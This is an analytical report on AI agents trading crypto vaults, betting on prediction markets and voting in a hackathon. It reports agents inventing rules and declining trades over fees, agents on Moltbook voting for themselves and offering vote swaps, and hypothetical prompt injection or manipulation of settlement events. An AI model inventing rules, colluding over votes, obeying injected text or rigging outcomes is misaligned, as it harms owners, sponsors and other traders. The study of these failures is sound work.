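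An agent that can only swap tokens can still lose most of an account through bad trades. DXRG also had considerable power because its software operated every vault. An attacker who took over that software could have bought a memecoin, made thousands of vaults buy it too, and then sold at the higher price. Nothing suggests that this happened. The limits on each vault protected users far better from theft by withdrawal than from misuse of the shared trading system.

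The protection also depended on who held the owner's secret key. The tool listed on skills.sh requires that key, which can be used to withdraw ether and change settings. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), an automated security check, rated the tool high-risk for this reason and warned of prompt injection through text from DXRG's servers. Few users were probably exposed, since skills.sh showed only three installs a week.

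DXRG told users that they could withdraw "anytime", but they could withdraw only ether that the agent hadn't spent. If the agent had bought memecoins, either the agent had to sell them first or the owner had to sell them through an emergency control. The sale would presumably incur the usual fee.

People were less shut out of trading than the advertising suggested. The prompt classed "buy now" and "sell 50%" as immediate orders, which the model had to carry out if they were feasible and the owner gave them high priority. An owner could therefore write a trade order in English and wait about five minutes for the agent to place it. The owner would have made nearly all of that decision, which matters when deciding who is responsible for the trade.

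### What went wrong before launch

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times over about three weeks. It ran groups of around 2,000 test agents and replayed 3,000 saved situations with different versions of the prompt. It also used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the reasoning behind 4,900 decisions. DXRG's paper reports several failures that had more to do with how the model read its instructions than with forecasting prices.

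In 57 percent of sell decisions, agents cited rules that nobody had written, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The list of recent decisions probably made this worse, because an agent could see its invented rule on the next call and treat it as precedent. After DXRG removed legal-sounding wording, added a statement that past decisions were only context, and prohibited invented thresholds, the share fell to 3 percent.

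That is a large improvement in what the agents wrote, but their behavior may have improved less. An agent can stop citing "Rule A" and still sell for the same bad reason. MEMEbench, a separate DXRG test, gives reason for this doubt. Over 18,560 calls, DXRG kept the market data the same and rotated the coins' names. Models chose coins named after animals more often, but their explanations cited the market data.

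Agents also gave too much weight to text early in the prompt. When the sentence about the 2.3 percent trading fee was in the eighth paragraph, only 3 percent of reasoning samples mentioned the fee. After DXRG moved the sentence to the first paragraph, 74 percent did. Many agents then declined to trade because of the fee even as prices moved, which DXRG calls fee paralysis. Fees were the leading reason for 32.5 percent of decisions to do nothing. That share fell below 10 percent after DXRG placed the fee next to a statement that the coins typically moved by 10 to 50 percent a day.

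Agents also treated numerical limits as targets. To control the pace of trading, DXRG gave each activity setting a rough minimum share of calls on which to do nothing. Agents on the highest setting ended up trading on 8.3 percent of calls, and those on the middle setting on 10.7 percent, so owners who chose the highest setting got less trading. DXRG restored the intended order by replacing the percentages with comparisons in words. Agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly a third, and some traded at every call to get back to it.

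The agents' most costly misreading was of the elimination rule. In one test, a memecoin called DOGPANTS crashed as it was about to be eliminated, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holders were due compensation, so keeping the coin could have been better than selling at the bottom. The prompt described the crash before the payout, and agents concluded that the investment had failed. DXRG rewrote the prompt to explain the payout first, and the share of ether that agents had invested later rose from 42.9 to 78.0 percent in the affected test group.

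DXRG says it gave the agents the facts and let them decide, but the final wording was less neutral than that. DXRG told agents that holding through an elimination made them eligible for compensation and that selling could forfeit it and add fees. In the same passage, it didn't mention that the leading memecoin, in which the compensation was paid, might also fall.

These edits were a few words long, and DXRG applied them to every agent. A change to a shared prompt can alter the behaviour of thousands of accounts whose owners have no say in it. DXRG avoided part of this risk by keeping the prompt and the model fixed throughout the 21 days.

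DXRG's headline reliability figure, a 99.9 percent success rate, is the share of trades that settled on the blockchain, among those that had already passed the software's checks. It therefore doesn't measure any of these failures, and even a purchase based on an invented rule would count as a success once it settled.

### Who gains when agents trade more?

Each swap cost 2.3 percent of its value. Liquidity providers, who supply the ether and coins in the pools, received 0.3 percent, and the other 2 percent was a "protocol fee". If prices don't change, an agent that swaps its whole balance keeps 97.7 percent of it, and a round trip (buying and then selling) leaves 95.5 percent. Ten round trips leave just under 63 percent (0.977²⁰), and the agent would then need a 59 percent gain to recover its loss.

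Small trades can add up to the same loss. An agent on the highest activity setting would make about 1,000 trades in 21 days if the harness called it 12 times an hour. If each trade moved 2 percent of the account, fees would take about 37 percent of it.

Most accounts must have lost much less than that. At 2.3 percent, $20 million of volume produces about $460,000 in fees, or 7.5 percent of the $6.1 million that users had deposited by the second day. The true share is lower, because the number of users more than doubled afterwards. Very active agents, however, would have lost a larger share to fees than the average.

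About $400,000 of the total was the protocol fee. DXRG's paper gives the rate but not the recipient. Platform operators often keep such fees, but DXRG may have spent some of the money on computing or on compensating holders of eliminated memecoins. If DXRG kept any of it, the company earned more when agents traded more, and it also decided that they were trading too little.

DXRG says it aimed for "calibrated fee awareness", meaning that agents should pay enough attention to fees to avoid reflexive overtrading, but put opportunity ahead of cost under some owner settings and market conditions. It also wanted to catch agents that were slow to invest at the start even though their owners' instructions justified a purchase. This explanation is reasonable, because an agent that trades less when its owner asks for more activity is faulty, regardless of who collects the fee.

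DXRG also added rules that would have reduced its fee income, which suggests that it cared about more than trading volume. In the final prompt, DXRG asked agents to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a coin they had just sold. It barred "idle ETH urgency", an invented need to spend spare ether, as a reason to trade, and it required agents to do nothing if they couldn't justify a trade from the text they were given.

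However, DXRG judged its changes by how often agents traded, how much ether they invested and what reasons they gave, none of which measures whether the owner ended up with more money. Many of the test agents also had randomly generated settings, so the judgement that they invested too little was based partly on settings no real owner had chosen.

The remedy for fee paralysis is also questionable. Comparing a 2.3 percent fee with daily price moves of 10 to 50 percent makes the fee look small, but the agent is certain to pay the fee, while the price may move either way. If a coin will either rise or fall by 10 percent, an agent that buys and later sells, paying the fee each time, needs a rise about 74 percent of the time to break even on average. If the move is 50 percent, it still needs a rise about 55 percent of the time. Agents that can't predict prices should be reluctant to trade at these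 fees, and most of the models in Alpha Arena gave little sign that they could predict them.

Trading volume may also have affected what users received at the end. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) reports that participants could claim up to 75 million of the surviving coins, or 7.5 percent of the one billion supply. Shares were weighted 80 percent by how much users' vaults had traded and 20 percent by time active and "retention". The review is a weak source, since it gives 16 coins and 36,000 agents where DXRG's own records show 12 and 3,505. If its account of the payout is right, and if users knew the formula during the event, they had a reason to choose more active settings even when the trades themselves lost money. Senpi's minimum trading volume creates the same kind of incentive.

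A platform paid per trade can fairly fix an agent that ignores its owner's request to trade more. It has a much weaker case for making agents in general more willing to trade, because owners bear the loss if the extra trades are unprofitable. DXRG could have strengthened its case by publishing the results after fees for each version of the prompt. A flat fee would have removed the incentive to encourage trading, but users who rarely traded would then have subsidized those who traded often.

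### Moving together without talking

On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults (45 percent) bought FEET within one hour, although the agents could not message one another.

Chance can't explain this. If every agent had used the highest activity setting, only bought, and picked among the 12 memecoins at random, about 540 vaults would have bought FEET in an hour with 12 calls. At the event's average trading rate, with purchases making up half the trades, about 70 would have.

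DXRG's paper describes how such a crowd can form. At each call, an agent received each coin's recent price changes, trading volume and net flow of money. When a few agents bought FEET, these figures rose, and the agents that the harness called next received data showing that the coin was attracting buyers. When those agents bought it too, the figures rose again. The agents were in effect communicating through the market.

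The total number of purchases can be very sensitive to how many more each one triggers. If each purchase leads to *R* more on average, where *R* is below 1, one initial purchase produces 1/(1 − *R*) purchases in total, counting itself. That total is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 20 when *R* is 0.95. When many agents share a model and a prompt, they are likely to find the same figures persuasive at the same moment, which raises *R*.

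Agents can also make similar trades without reacting to one another, because two copies of a model that receive the same market data will often give the same answer. This is hard to tell apart from copying by looking only at the trades. The elimination rule in DX Terminal Pro gave agents another reason to crowd into popular coins. DXRG doesn't claim to have separated these causes, but it thinks the shared model, prompt and market data probably amplified the crowding.

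DXRG stored the details of every call, so it could rerun those from the hour of the FEET purchases with a different model, or with recent trading volume removed from the prompt. If the agents still chose FEET without seeing the volume, copying would be a less likely explanation.

Selling together is more dangerous for users, because each sale lowers the price for those still waiting to sell. In the largest case, agents made 438 sales of POOPCOIN, typically 9.5 seconds apart. DXRG defined a "sell cascade" as at least ten vaults selling the same coin within ten minutes, and counted 3,878 of them during the event.

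Many of the 3,878 cascades may have been ordinary trading, because the definition of a cascade is easy to meet. If half of the 300,000 onchain actions were sales, agents made about 50 sales in an average ten-minute period. Once only five coins were left, that would be ten sales per coin even if no agent was following another. The FEET and POOPCOIN episodes are therefore better evidence of herding than the total number of cascades.

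DXRG reports that 92.9 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same coin, and attributes this to owners' different settings and holdings. But this figure could be high even if nearly all agents traded in the same direction, because a single sale among hundreds of purchases is enough for a period to count as two-sided. If 50 agents trade a coin and each independently has a 95 percent chance of buying, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one sells.

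Using several models might reduce the crowding, since the models in Alpha Arena traded quite differently under the same instructions. But the effect might be limited, because MEMEbench found similar preferences for certain names in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen. Crowding can also occur without real money. In DXRG's 2025 simulation, 36,651 agents traded with play money, and a few of the 5,777 coins they created drew most of the attention.

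The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, is studying the question in a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* compares language-model agents with simpler agents that follow fixed rules, and looks for what makes them act alike and what amplifies this similarity under stress. DX Terminal Pro had no such comparison, since all of its agents used one model and one prompt template.

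DXRG did set some hard limits on trading. It limited how far a single trade could move the price, and it capped each purchase of a newly launched coin at 0.01 ether. That cap rose by 0.01 ether every five minutes and disappeared after 50 minutes, so by the third day it would no longer have applied to a coin launched at the start. Both limits applied to each trade separately, so neither could stop a thousand agents from making small purchases in the same hour.

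### How users fared

DXRG's paper gives no overall profit or loss for users, but its partial results suggest that most active users lost money. The active group with the highest share of profitable users consisted of 87 owners who used the sliders and wrote strategies but never chatted with their agents. In that group, 41 percent finished with more than they had put in, after fees, so most users in every active group failed to make a profit.

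Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. If the 41 percent ceiling applies to the first group, at most about 10 percent of the second group made a profit.

This doesn't show that specific instructions caused the better results. Users chose their own instructions, and those who wrote exit conditions may have had more experience or deposited at a better time. The same caution applies to DXRG's finding that vaults with mostly Chinese instructions did better than those with mostly English ones. Qwen may understand Chinese instructions better, but the two groups also differed in how active they were and how specific their strategies were. DXRG acknowledges that all these comparisons are observational. Its strongest causal evidence comes from the prompt tests before launch, which measured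 behaviour rather than profit.

The market's structure also gave reason to expect losses, because no outside buyers could bring in money until the last coin opened to the public. Any ether a vault gained had to come from another vault or from the pools' starting reserves, while fees steadily took money out of trading. The agents could have become much better at predicting prices without making their owners richer as a group.

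Even the reported profits may be partly unrealized, because DXRG compared the final value of each vault with what its owner had put in. Suppose a pool contains 100 ether and 1,000 coins, so each coin has a price of 0.1 ether. Another 1,000 coins held in vaults would be worth 100 ether at that price, but selling them all into the pool would bring in only 50 ether before fees. Once the surviving coin opened for public trading, buyers might have paid more, or the price might have collapsed.

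Deposits, withdrawals and trades are on the public blockchain, and DXRG provided a leaderboard that ranked vaults by profit, so an outside researcher could calculate what users gained or lost as a group. Counting only the ether users eventually withdrew or received for their coins would avoid relying on the paper value of the surviving coin.

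## Prediction Arena: AI models betting on real events

Six leading language models bet real money on live prediction markets for 57 days in early 2026, and all six lost money. Arcada Labs, the company behind the *Prediction Arena* benchmark, gave each model $10,000, ran the harness and wrote up the results. It therefore has an interest in presenting real-money betting as a useful and safe way to test models.

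### How a contract pays

A prediction-market contract has two sides, Yes and No, and the side that proves right pays $1. If one trader will pay 20 cents for Yes and another will pay 80 cents for No, the exchange can match them, hold the dollar and give it to the winner. A Yes buyer who correctly estimates the chance at 25 percent expects to gain 5 cents per contract before fees.

Traders can also exit before the event. On Kalshi, a US exchange, someone who holds Yes exits by buying No, and the exchange cancels the pair and pays $1. A trader who buys Yes at 20 cents and later buys No at 65 cents spends 85 cents in total and makes 15 cents before fees. Exiting early costs money because buying prices are often 2 to 5 cents above selling prices. Arcada therefore valued open positions at what someone would currently pay for them.

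A bettor's payout depends on a contract's official result, which may differ from what happened. The exchange settles a contract according to a source named in its rules, such as the readings from one weather station. If traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* describes a lawsuit that followed one such vote. The traders say that a company filing proved them right and that Polymarket changed the terms afterwards.

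### Six models on two exchanges

The models traded on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, the harness sent each model current prices, settlement rules, its open positions and a summary of its recent wins and losses. All six chose from the same 29 series of contracts, on subjects such as temperatures, inflation and streaming rankings. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for bets.

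| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return, 57 days | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.00% |

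The Kalshi accounts together lost $14,368, or 24 percent of their capital. Weather contracts made up 71 to 97 percent of each model's settled positions, so the ranking mostly measures how well a model with web search can bet on the weather. This is a hard test because weather experts also trade in these markets.

Luck also affected the models' ranking. Grok 4.20 had gained 10.9 percent in a 23-day run before the study and was 15.5 percent ahead on 6 February, but it finished 20 percent down.

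The paper emphasizes that Grok 4.20 won 71.4 percent of its settled bets on Polymarket, but the model lost money there. GLM won only 10.5 percent of its settled bets and almost broke even. A contract bought at 90 cents has to win nine times in ten to break even, while one bought at 10 cents has to win only once in ten. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the prices paid, and the paper is wrong to treat 50 percent as the score for random guessing.

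Arcada also contrasts an average loss of 1.1 percent on Polymarket with one of 22.6 percent on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but the Kalshi figure doesn't fit the paper's other results. The Kalshi accounts were down 13.8 percent on average by 14 February and 24 percent by 9 March. If they had lost 22.6 percent since 9 February, they would have been down less than 2 percent on that date and then lost 12 percentage points in five days. The models probably did do better on Polymarket, but that may be partly because some of them hardly bet there.

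Four newer models traded pretend money for three days in March. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06 percent. Three days is too short to rank them. Their orders also always went through, whereas the live models' orders often failed because nobody would trade at the price.

### What each limit prevents

The software checks before each order that the agent has enough money to cover it, so an agent that miscounts its balance can't run up a debt. After every round of trading, the software also compares its records with the exchange's so that a bookkeeping error doesn't make the next check inaccurate.

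Because the agents can't borrow, they pay for every contract in full and can't lose more than they paid. Unlike in Alpha Arena, the exchange can't forcibly close a position after a small price move.

The ban on transfers keeps one agent's losses from affecting another's account. It also prevents an agent from sending money to a stranger, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, or to another agent to raise that agent's ranking. However, an outsider could still take an agent's money through a valid trade. Someone could offer nearly worthless contracts at 90 cents and plant a web page claiming that the event was certain, and an agent that believed the page would buy them. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the cap of 15 percent of the account per market would have limited the loss to about $1,500 in each market.

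The cap protects an account less when its bets are related. An agent can put its whole account into seven markets, and several temperature contracts may depend on the same weather. On 11 February, several of Grok 4.20's related positions settled against it, and the account fell 9 percent in just over five hours.

The list of permitted tools may be the most important limit. The harness rejects any other tool call, so the agents can't run programs, read the operator's files or send messages. This removes most ways of stealing secret keys or interfering with the events they bet on. Arcada says people also monitored the agents, but it doesn't report how often they checked or whether they ever intervened.

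### Effects on other traders

Arcada claims that its benchmark has "no real-world externalities", meaning no effects on outsiders, arguing that the agents' positions were too small relative to the market to materially influence prices.

Taken literally, the claim is false. The trades took place on public exchanges, so the $14,368 went to other traders and to the exchanges in fees. Those traders chose to bet, and most would presumably welcome a losing opponent, but the trades still affected them.

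The narrower claim about prices is plausible for busy markets. Under the 15 percent cap, six agents that started with $10,000 each could together put about $9,000 into one contract. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi's climate and weather category was on pace for $1.1 billion in annual volume, or about $3 million a day, after growing 500 percent in a year. The category was probably much smaller during the study, but popular temperature contracts could still have absorbed bets of that size.

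The claim is doubtful for quieter markets. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000. A $9,000 position would equal 11 percent of that median. A simulation study, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), found that large bettors shift prices in proportion to their share of the market's capital, so an agent's effect depends on the contract. Arcada also reported that orders often found no counterparty, which suggests that some of its markets were thin.

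Arcada kept records of all 2,916 Kalshi trades, so it could measure how far prices moved after each trade and how quickly they went back, but the paper doesn't include that test. People outside the market also use these prices as forecasts, and Kalshi's probabilities are due to appear in the Weather Channel app.

### Profiting by changing the result

An agent that bets on an event may be able to bring it about, a risk that is rarely as great with a fund that holds ordinary shares. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 Yes contracts at $0.20 each, for $2,000. They pay $10,000 in total if the event happens. If the event has a 20 percent chance of happening, the agent expects to break even. Influencing the result is therefore worth up to $8,000 to the agent, or $100 for each percentage point it adds to the probability.

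Making an unlikely event happen offers the largest reward. At 2 cents each, $2,000 buys 100,000 contracts, which would yield a $98,000 profit if the event happened and enough people were willing to sell. Prediction Arena's cap limits how much an agent can spend, not how much it can win, so a $1,500 position at 2 cents would still pay $75,000. A cap on the payout would limit the incentive more directly.

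Human bettors appear to have already acted on this incentive. Polymarket used the temperature sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the city's daily high, and in April 2026 the sensor twice recorded sudden evening spikes. On 15 April the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees Celsius in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. One account turned less than $30 into $13,990 on the first spike, and another turned $119 into about $21,000 on the second, according to Fanatik's *Schema incredibilă prin care a măsluit un pariu pe meteo!*, a Romanian article that relays reporting by the Financial Times.

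France's weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. Members of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a hairdryer, but Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the cause was unconfirmed. Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a sensor at another airport, which leaves the incentive to tamper in place. The readings also help keep the airport safe, so tampering could endanger people who never placed a bet.

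Bettors can also try to change a settlement by pressuring the person who supplies the facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that bettors threatened Emanuel Fabian, a Times of Israel journalist, over his report of a missile strike, and that at least one offered him a share of the profits to change it. He refused and went to the police.

The largest sums come from bets on the price of bitcoin. Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if bitcoin ends the window higher than it started, and until August 2026 a single price reading decided the result. Someone holding Yes could therefore buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to push it above its starting price. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that net orders on the Binance exchange in the final ten seconds rose by about 50 percent after the contract launched. When an unusually heavy burst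 of orders ran against a side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows.

Real news can also cause a burst of orders and upset a near-certain bet, so those losses alone don't prove manipulation. Stronger evidence is that part of the price move reversed within ten seconds, and that the pattern largely disappeared once Polymarket began settling bets on a 60-second average, which gives a ten-second push only a sixth as much weight. Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million in gains over two months to 821 wallets. They chose the wallets for their profits in the suspicious windows, so some owners may just have been lucky.

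These cases differ from betting on inside knowledge. Bitcoinist's *Google Engineer Arrested For Using Company's Own Search Data* reports that prosecutors accuse a man of winning about $1.2 million by knowing Google's search rankings in advance, not by altering them.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent changing an event, or the source used to settle a bet on it, in order to win. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because observers can't tell from a Polymarket wallet whether a person or a program controls it. Some of the 821 wallets probably belonged to automated traders, given how precisely they would have had to time their orders, but those traders weren't necessarily language-model agents.

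The nearest example is a contract on whether an agent from Moltbook, the social network for agents, would sue a human by 28 February 2026. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* shows $663,000 in volume and final trades close to 99.9 cents for Yes. The contract resolved to Yes if a lawsuit was filed, even if the court dismissed it, and a person could file on an agent's behalf. An agent's owner could therefore have bought Yes cheaply and then filed a lawsuit. No evidence has emerged that anyone who filed held a bet.

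Arcada told its models to maximise profit, but their short list of tools kept them from interfering with the events they bet on. An owner who gives the same instruction to an agent with more tools has no such protection. An agent with accounts at both Polymarket and a cryptocurrency exchange could try to push bitcoin's price, and one with email could write to a journalist. Prediction Arena's contracts included some on rankings of AI models. DeFi Rate reports that one month's markets on one such ranking, Arena's text leaderboard, drew about $1.95 million in trading. The leaderboard relies on users' votes, so an agent with a web browser could try to vote for the model it had backed.

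### Prizes without stakes

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tests AI forecasters without asking entrants to bet. Instead, entrants' bots submit probabilities. Under the competition rules, entry is free and an algorithm normally allocates the prizes. The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered $58,000 in prizes, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided credits to run the models.

Entrants therefore have no deposit to lose and no counterparty to exploit, and the platform earns no fees from encouraging them to trade more. A bot also can't raise its stake on a question whose answer its owner can influence. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* gives a $50,000 pool and 300 to 500 questions for each main tournament, so the average question accounts for $100 to $167 of prize money across all entrants. In the fortnightly MiniBench contests, which award $1,000 over about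 60 questions, the average is about $17. One question can matter more in a close contest, but an entrant would still gain far less than $8,000 by heating a thermometer.

However, such a tournament can't test whether an agent finds a counterparty, allows for fees or bets a sensible amount. Arcada says its benchmark goes further and shows how models behave "under real financial pressure". But the money belonged to Arcada, and the study never compared how the same model behaved with real and pretend money, so there is no evidence that the models responded to any pressure.

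Owners competing for prizes still have reasons to cheat. An owner with two accounts could submit opposite forecasts on uncertain questions and collect the prize for whichever bot did well. Metaculus allows each user only one prize-eligible bot, but entry is free, so an extra identity costs almost nothing. If most of the prize money goes to the top few, an owner may also gain from making a bot's forecasts more extreme than the evidence justifies, for the same reason that rank-based prizes encourage risky trading.

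Owners might also secretly help their bots. Metaculus bans human involvement in the forecasts and reserves the right to inspect a bot's code. Under an earlier set of Metaculus rules, updating a bot to do well on questions that were still open counted as having a human in the loop, though general improvements were allowed. The final code may not reveal why an owner made a change, but dated copies of each version would at least let reviewers check which questions were open at the time.

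## The USDC hackathon on Moltbook: agents voting on a $30,000 prize

In February 2026 Circle, the issuer of USDC, offered $30,000 in a software contest on Moltbook. It asked the competing agents to submit projects and choose the winners by vote, with no human judges. Software entries have to be judged because, unlike in a forecasting tournament, later events don't show who was right.

Circle wants agents to pay one another in USDC, so it had an interest in the contest looking successful. It announced the event on 3 February in *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbook* (2026) as an experiment in letting agents make economic decisions. Three days after voting closed, Circle's *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) praised the winning projects and reported more than 1,800 votes. It admitted that many agents had got the entry format wrong, but left out self-votes, vote trading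 and the possibility that people had posed as agents. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) covered these a month later. This later analysis is more credible because much of it is unflattering to Circle, although Circle still decided what to count.

### The rules

Circle gave the agents a skill, which is a text file of instructions that an agent reads before a task. It had three main rules:

- Choose one of three tracks: Agentic Commerce, Smart Contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) or Skill.
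- Vote for five other projects, starting at least a day after the contest opened.
- Follow a set format for entries and votes.

Circle wanted agents to discuss a wide range of entries, and it wanted to see how well they handled instructions with several parts. It also hoped to avoid a deadlock between submitting and voting. Circle used the one-day delay to test whether agents would come back to Moltbook to vote.

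The full file, listed in ClawHub's directory of skills as *Usdc Hackathon*, set additional rules for voting. Before voting, an agent had to check that a project's code was accessible and that any blockchain contract existed. It then had to score the project from 1 to 5 on completion, technical depth, creativity, usefulness and presentation, and vote only if the total was at least 15. A vote was a public comment that began with a set tag and explained what the agent liked. Each agent had to cast at least five votes, with no maximum. Circle told entrants to use test networks only, so the prize was the only real money involved.

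The file lets agents enter all three tracks, which conflicts with the first rule in Circle's analysis. ClawHub lists 16 versions of the file, so entrants may not all have read the same rules.

### What the agents did

By the 8 February deadline, agents had cast 1,851 votes on 204 submissions. Of those, 499 votes (27 percent) went to invalid entries. Many entrants left the required tag out of their titles, and others invented tracks that suited their projects.

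Some agents voted for themselves or voted repeatedly for the same project. Many of the agents behind top projects were ineligible because they never voted for five others. Circle says some of these projects would have won if their agents had followed all the rules. The 204 entrants would have needed only 1,020 votes to meet the requirement, so a general shortage of votes can't explain this.

The prizes went to three projects that stayed eligible. ClawRouter lets agents buy computing from language models with USDC, ClawShield checks skills for code that steals credentials, and MoltDAO lets agents vote on how to spend a shared fund. Nothing suggests that any of the three traded votes.

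Other agents did try to trade votes. An agent's account offered to vote for other projects in return for votes, and its post drew 99 comments, a level of interest Circle found alarming. The contest drew 9,712 comments, or about 48 per submission, so 99 is roughly twice the average. But comment counts on Moltbook were a poor measure of interest that week. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts left about 118,000 comments on 5 February alone, the second day of voting. Circle doesn't say how many of the 99 comments accepted the offer or how many swaps took place, so the effect on the result is unknown.

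Circle also mentions that agents tried to send tokens to the agent running the hackathon. It doesn't say why, and the attempts could have been bribes, tips or mistakes.

### Confused agents, cheating agents or people

An agent that invents a track or skips the required votes gains nothing and loses its chance at the prize, so the most likely explanation is that it failed to follow instructions. DX Terminal Pro's test agents made similar errors when they cited trading rules that nobody had written.

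Circle concludes that some agents that failed to meet the voting requirement could have done so and "just chose not to", because they had voted for themselves or several times for one project. Those votes show that the agents were able to vote, but not that they understood the rule. An agent that voted five times for one project may have thought it had done what Circle asked.

Self-votes and offers to swap votes help the entrant, so they look more like deliberate rule exploitation. But an agent that had worked out how to win by trading votes would presumably also have cast the five votes it needed to qualify. A plan would be more likely if the accounts that traded votes were usually careful to stay eligible, and confusion more likely if they broke the other rules as often as everyone else. Circle hasn't published this comparison.

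It is also unclear whether swapping votes broke the rules. Circle says its contest rules did not prevent it, and the file on ClawHub doesn't explicitly ban it. However, the file requires agents to base their votes "solely on the judging criteria", which don't include a promise of a vote in return. An agent that had read this requirement and still swapped votes was breaking a stated rule, even if Circle never enforced it.

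The third possibility is that people wrote some of the posts. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found only about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. Moltbook had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz had also found an open database that let outsiders edit posts. Moltbook secured it on 1 February, before the contest, but people could still post through their own agents' accounts. The hackathon's instruction file listed the commands for submitting and voting, which work the same way whether a person or an agent runs them. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that Moltbook required agents to pass a test before posting, but that people could pass it by hand or get a language model to do it.

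Li tried to estimate how common this was from the timing of posts. Agents built on OpenClaw, the software many entrants used, normally wake on a fixed schedule, such as every four hours, but a person can prompt one at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 means regular posting, which Li treats as a sign of an autonomous agent, and a ratio above 1 suggests human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8 percent had a ratio above 1.

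These figures make human involvement plausible, but they don't show how much there was in the contest. An agent can post irregularly without human help if it reacts to events, and a person can use a script to post at regular intervals. Li's evidence on the contest dates is also inconsistent. Moltbook restarted on 3 February after a 44-hour shutdown, and all agents had to log in again. Li says in one place that human-operated accounts returned first, and in another that agents on automatic schedules did.

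One of Li's findings is closer to vote trading. Accounts with very irregular timing published 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", karma being Moltbook's score for upvotes. That suggests somebody was running a campaign, though not necessarily typing each post. Circle gives a weaker example of human activity. The most upvoted comment on its contest announcement was the opening of the script of *Bee Movie*, a 2007 animated film. Because the comment was irrelevant, Circle thinks a person probably posted it, but language models can reproduce well-known internet jokes too.

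In a middle case, an agent posts on its own but follows its owner's plan. 10a Labs notes that owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. An owner could have told an agent to get as many votes as possible, or suggested the swap outright. The distinction matters for deciding who is responsible and whether the contest shows how agents behave when left alone.

### Asking chatbots to write the offer

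Circle tried to narrow down the explanations by asking chatbots to write a similar vote-exchange offer. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused. Others, such as GPT-5.2 Thinking, wrote it but warned that it might break contest rules. Circle therefore suggests that a person operating or steering an agent could explain the original post.

The check shows that at least one model, GPT-5.2, would write such an offer on request. GPT-5.2 was already in use during the contest (it was one of the models betting in Prediction Arena), so a model could have written the post.

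The refusals are much weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February, nine days after the contest closed (Epoch AI, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*), so it can't have written the post. Circle doesn't report how many times it asked each model or exactly what it asked. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may also have a long file of instructions from its owner and a feed full of other agents asking for votes. A model that refuses a direct request in a chat window might still make the offer when it is trying to win a contest, or the other way round.

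Most importantly, Circle tested whether models would write the offer when asked, which doesn't show whether an agent would think of it unprompted. To find out, Circle could give fresh agents the same instruction file, put them in a copy of the forum with no people in it, and count the offers. Running the test many times with each model would also show whether the behaviour was common or a fluke.

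### Why swapping votes pays

Vote swapping is a form of collusion, like price-fixing, but it hurts the sponsor and the other entrants rather than customers. A small game shows why swapping votes is so tempting. Suppose agents A and B each have a project in the contest, the winner of a track gets $10,000, and each vote an agent receives raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is worth $100 to the agent that receives it. A and B must each vote either for the other or for some third project, and neither cares which third project does well.

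| | B votes for A | B votes for a third project |
|---|---|---|
| A votes for B | A gains $100, B gains $100 | A gains nothing, B gains $100 |
| A votes for a third project | A gains $100, B gains nothing | Neither gains |

A's gain depends entirely on what B does. If the two can't communicate, A has no reason to prefer B's project to any other. But once A offers to trade votes with B, B can choose between $100 and nothing.

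The risk of being cheated isn't much of a deterrent either. If A votes first and B breaks its promise, A gets nothing in return, just as if it had voted for a third project. In many other deals, the party that goes first can lose something, but A was going to give its vote away anyway. Votes were also public comments, so A could check whether B had kept its promise before dealing with B again.

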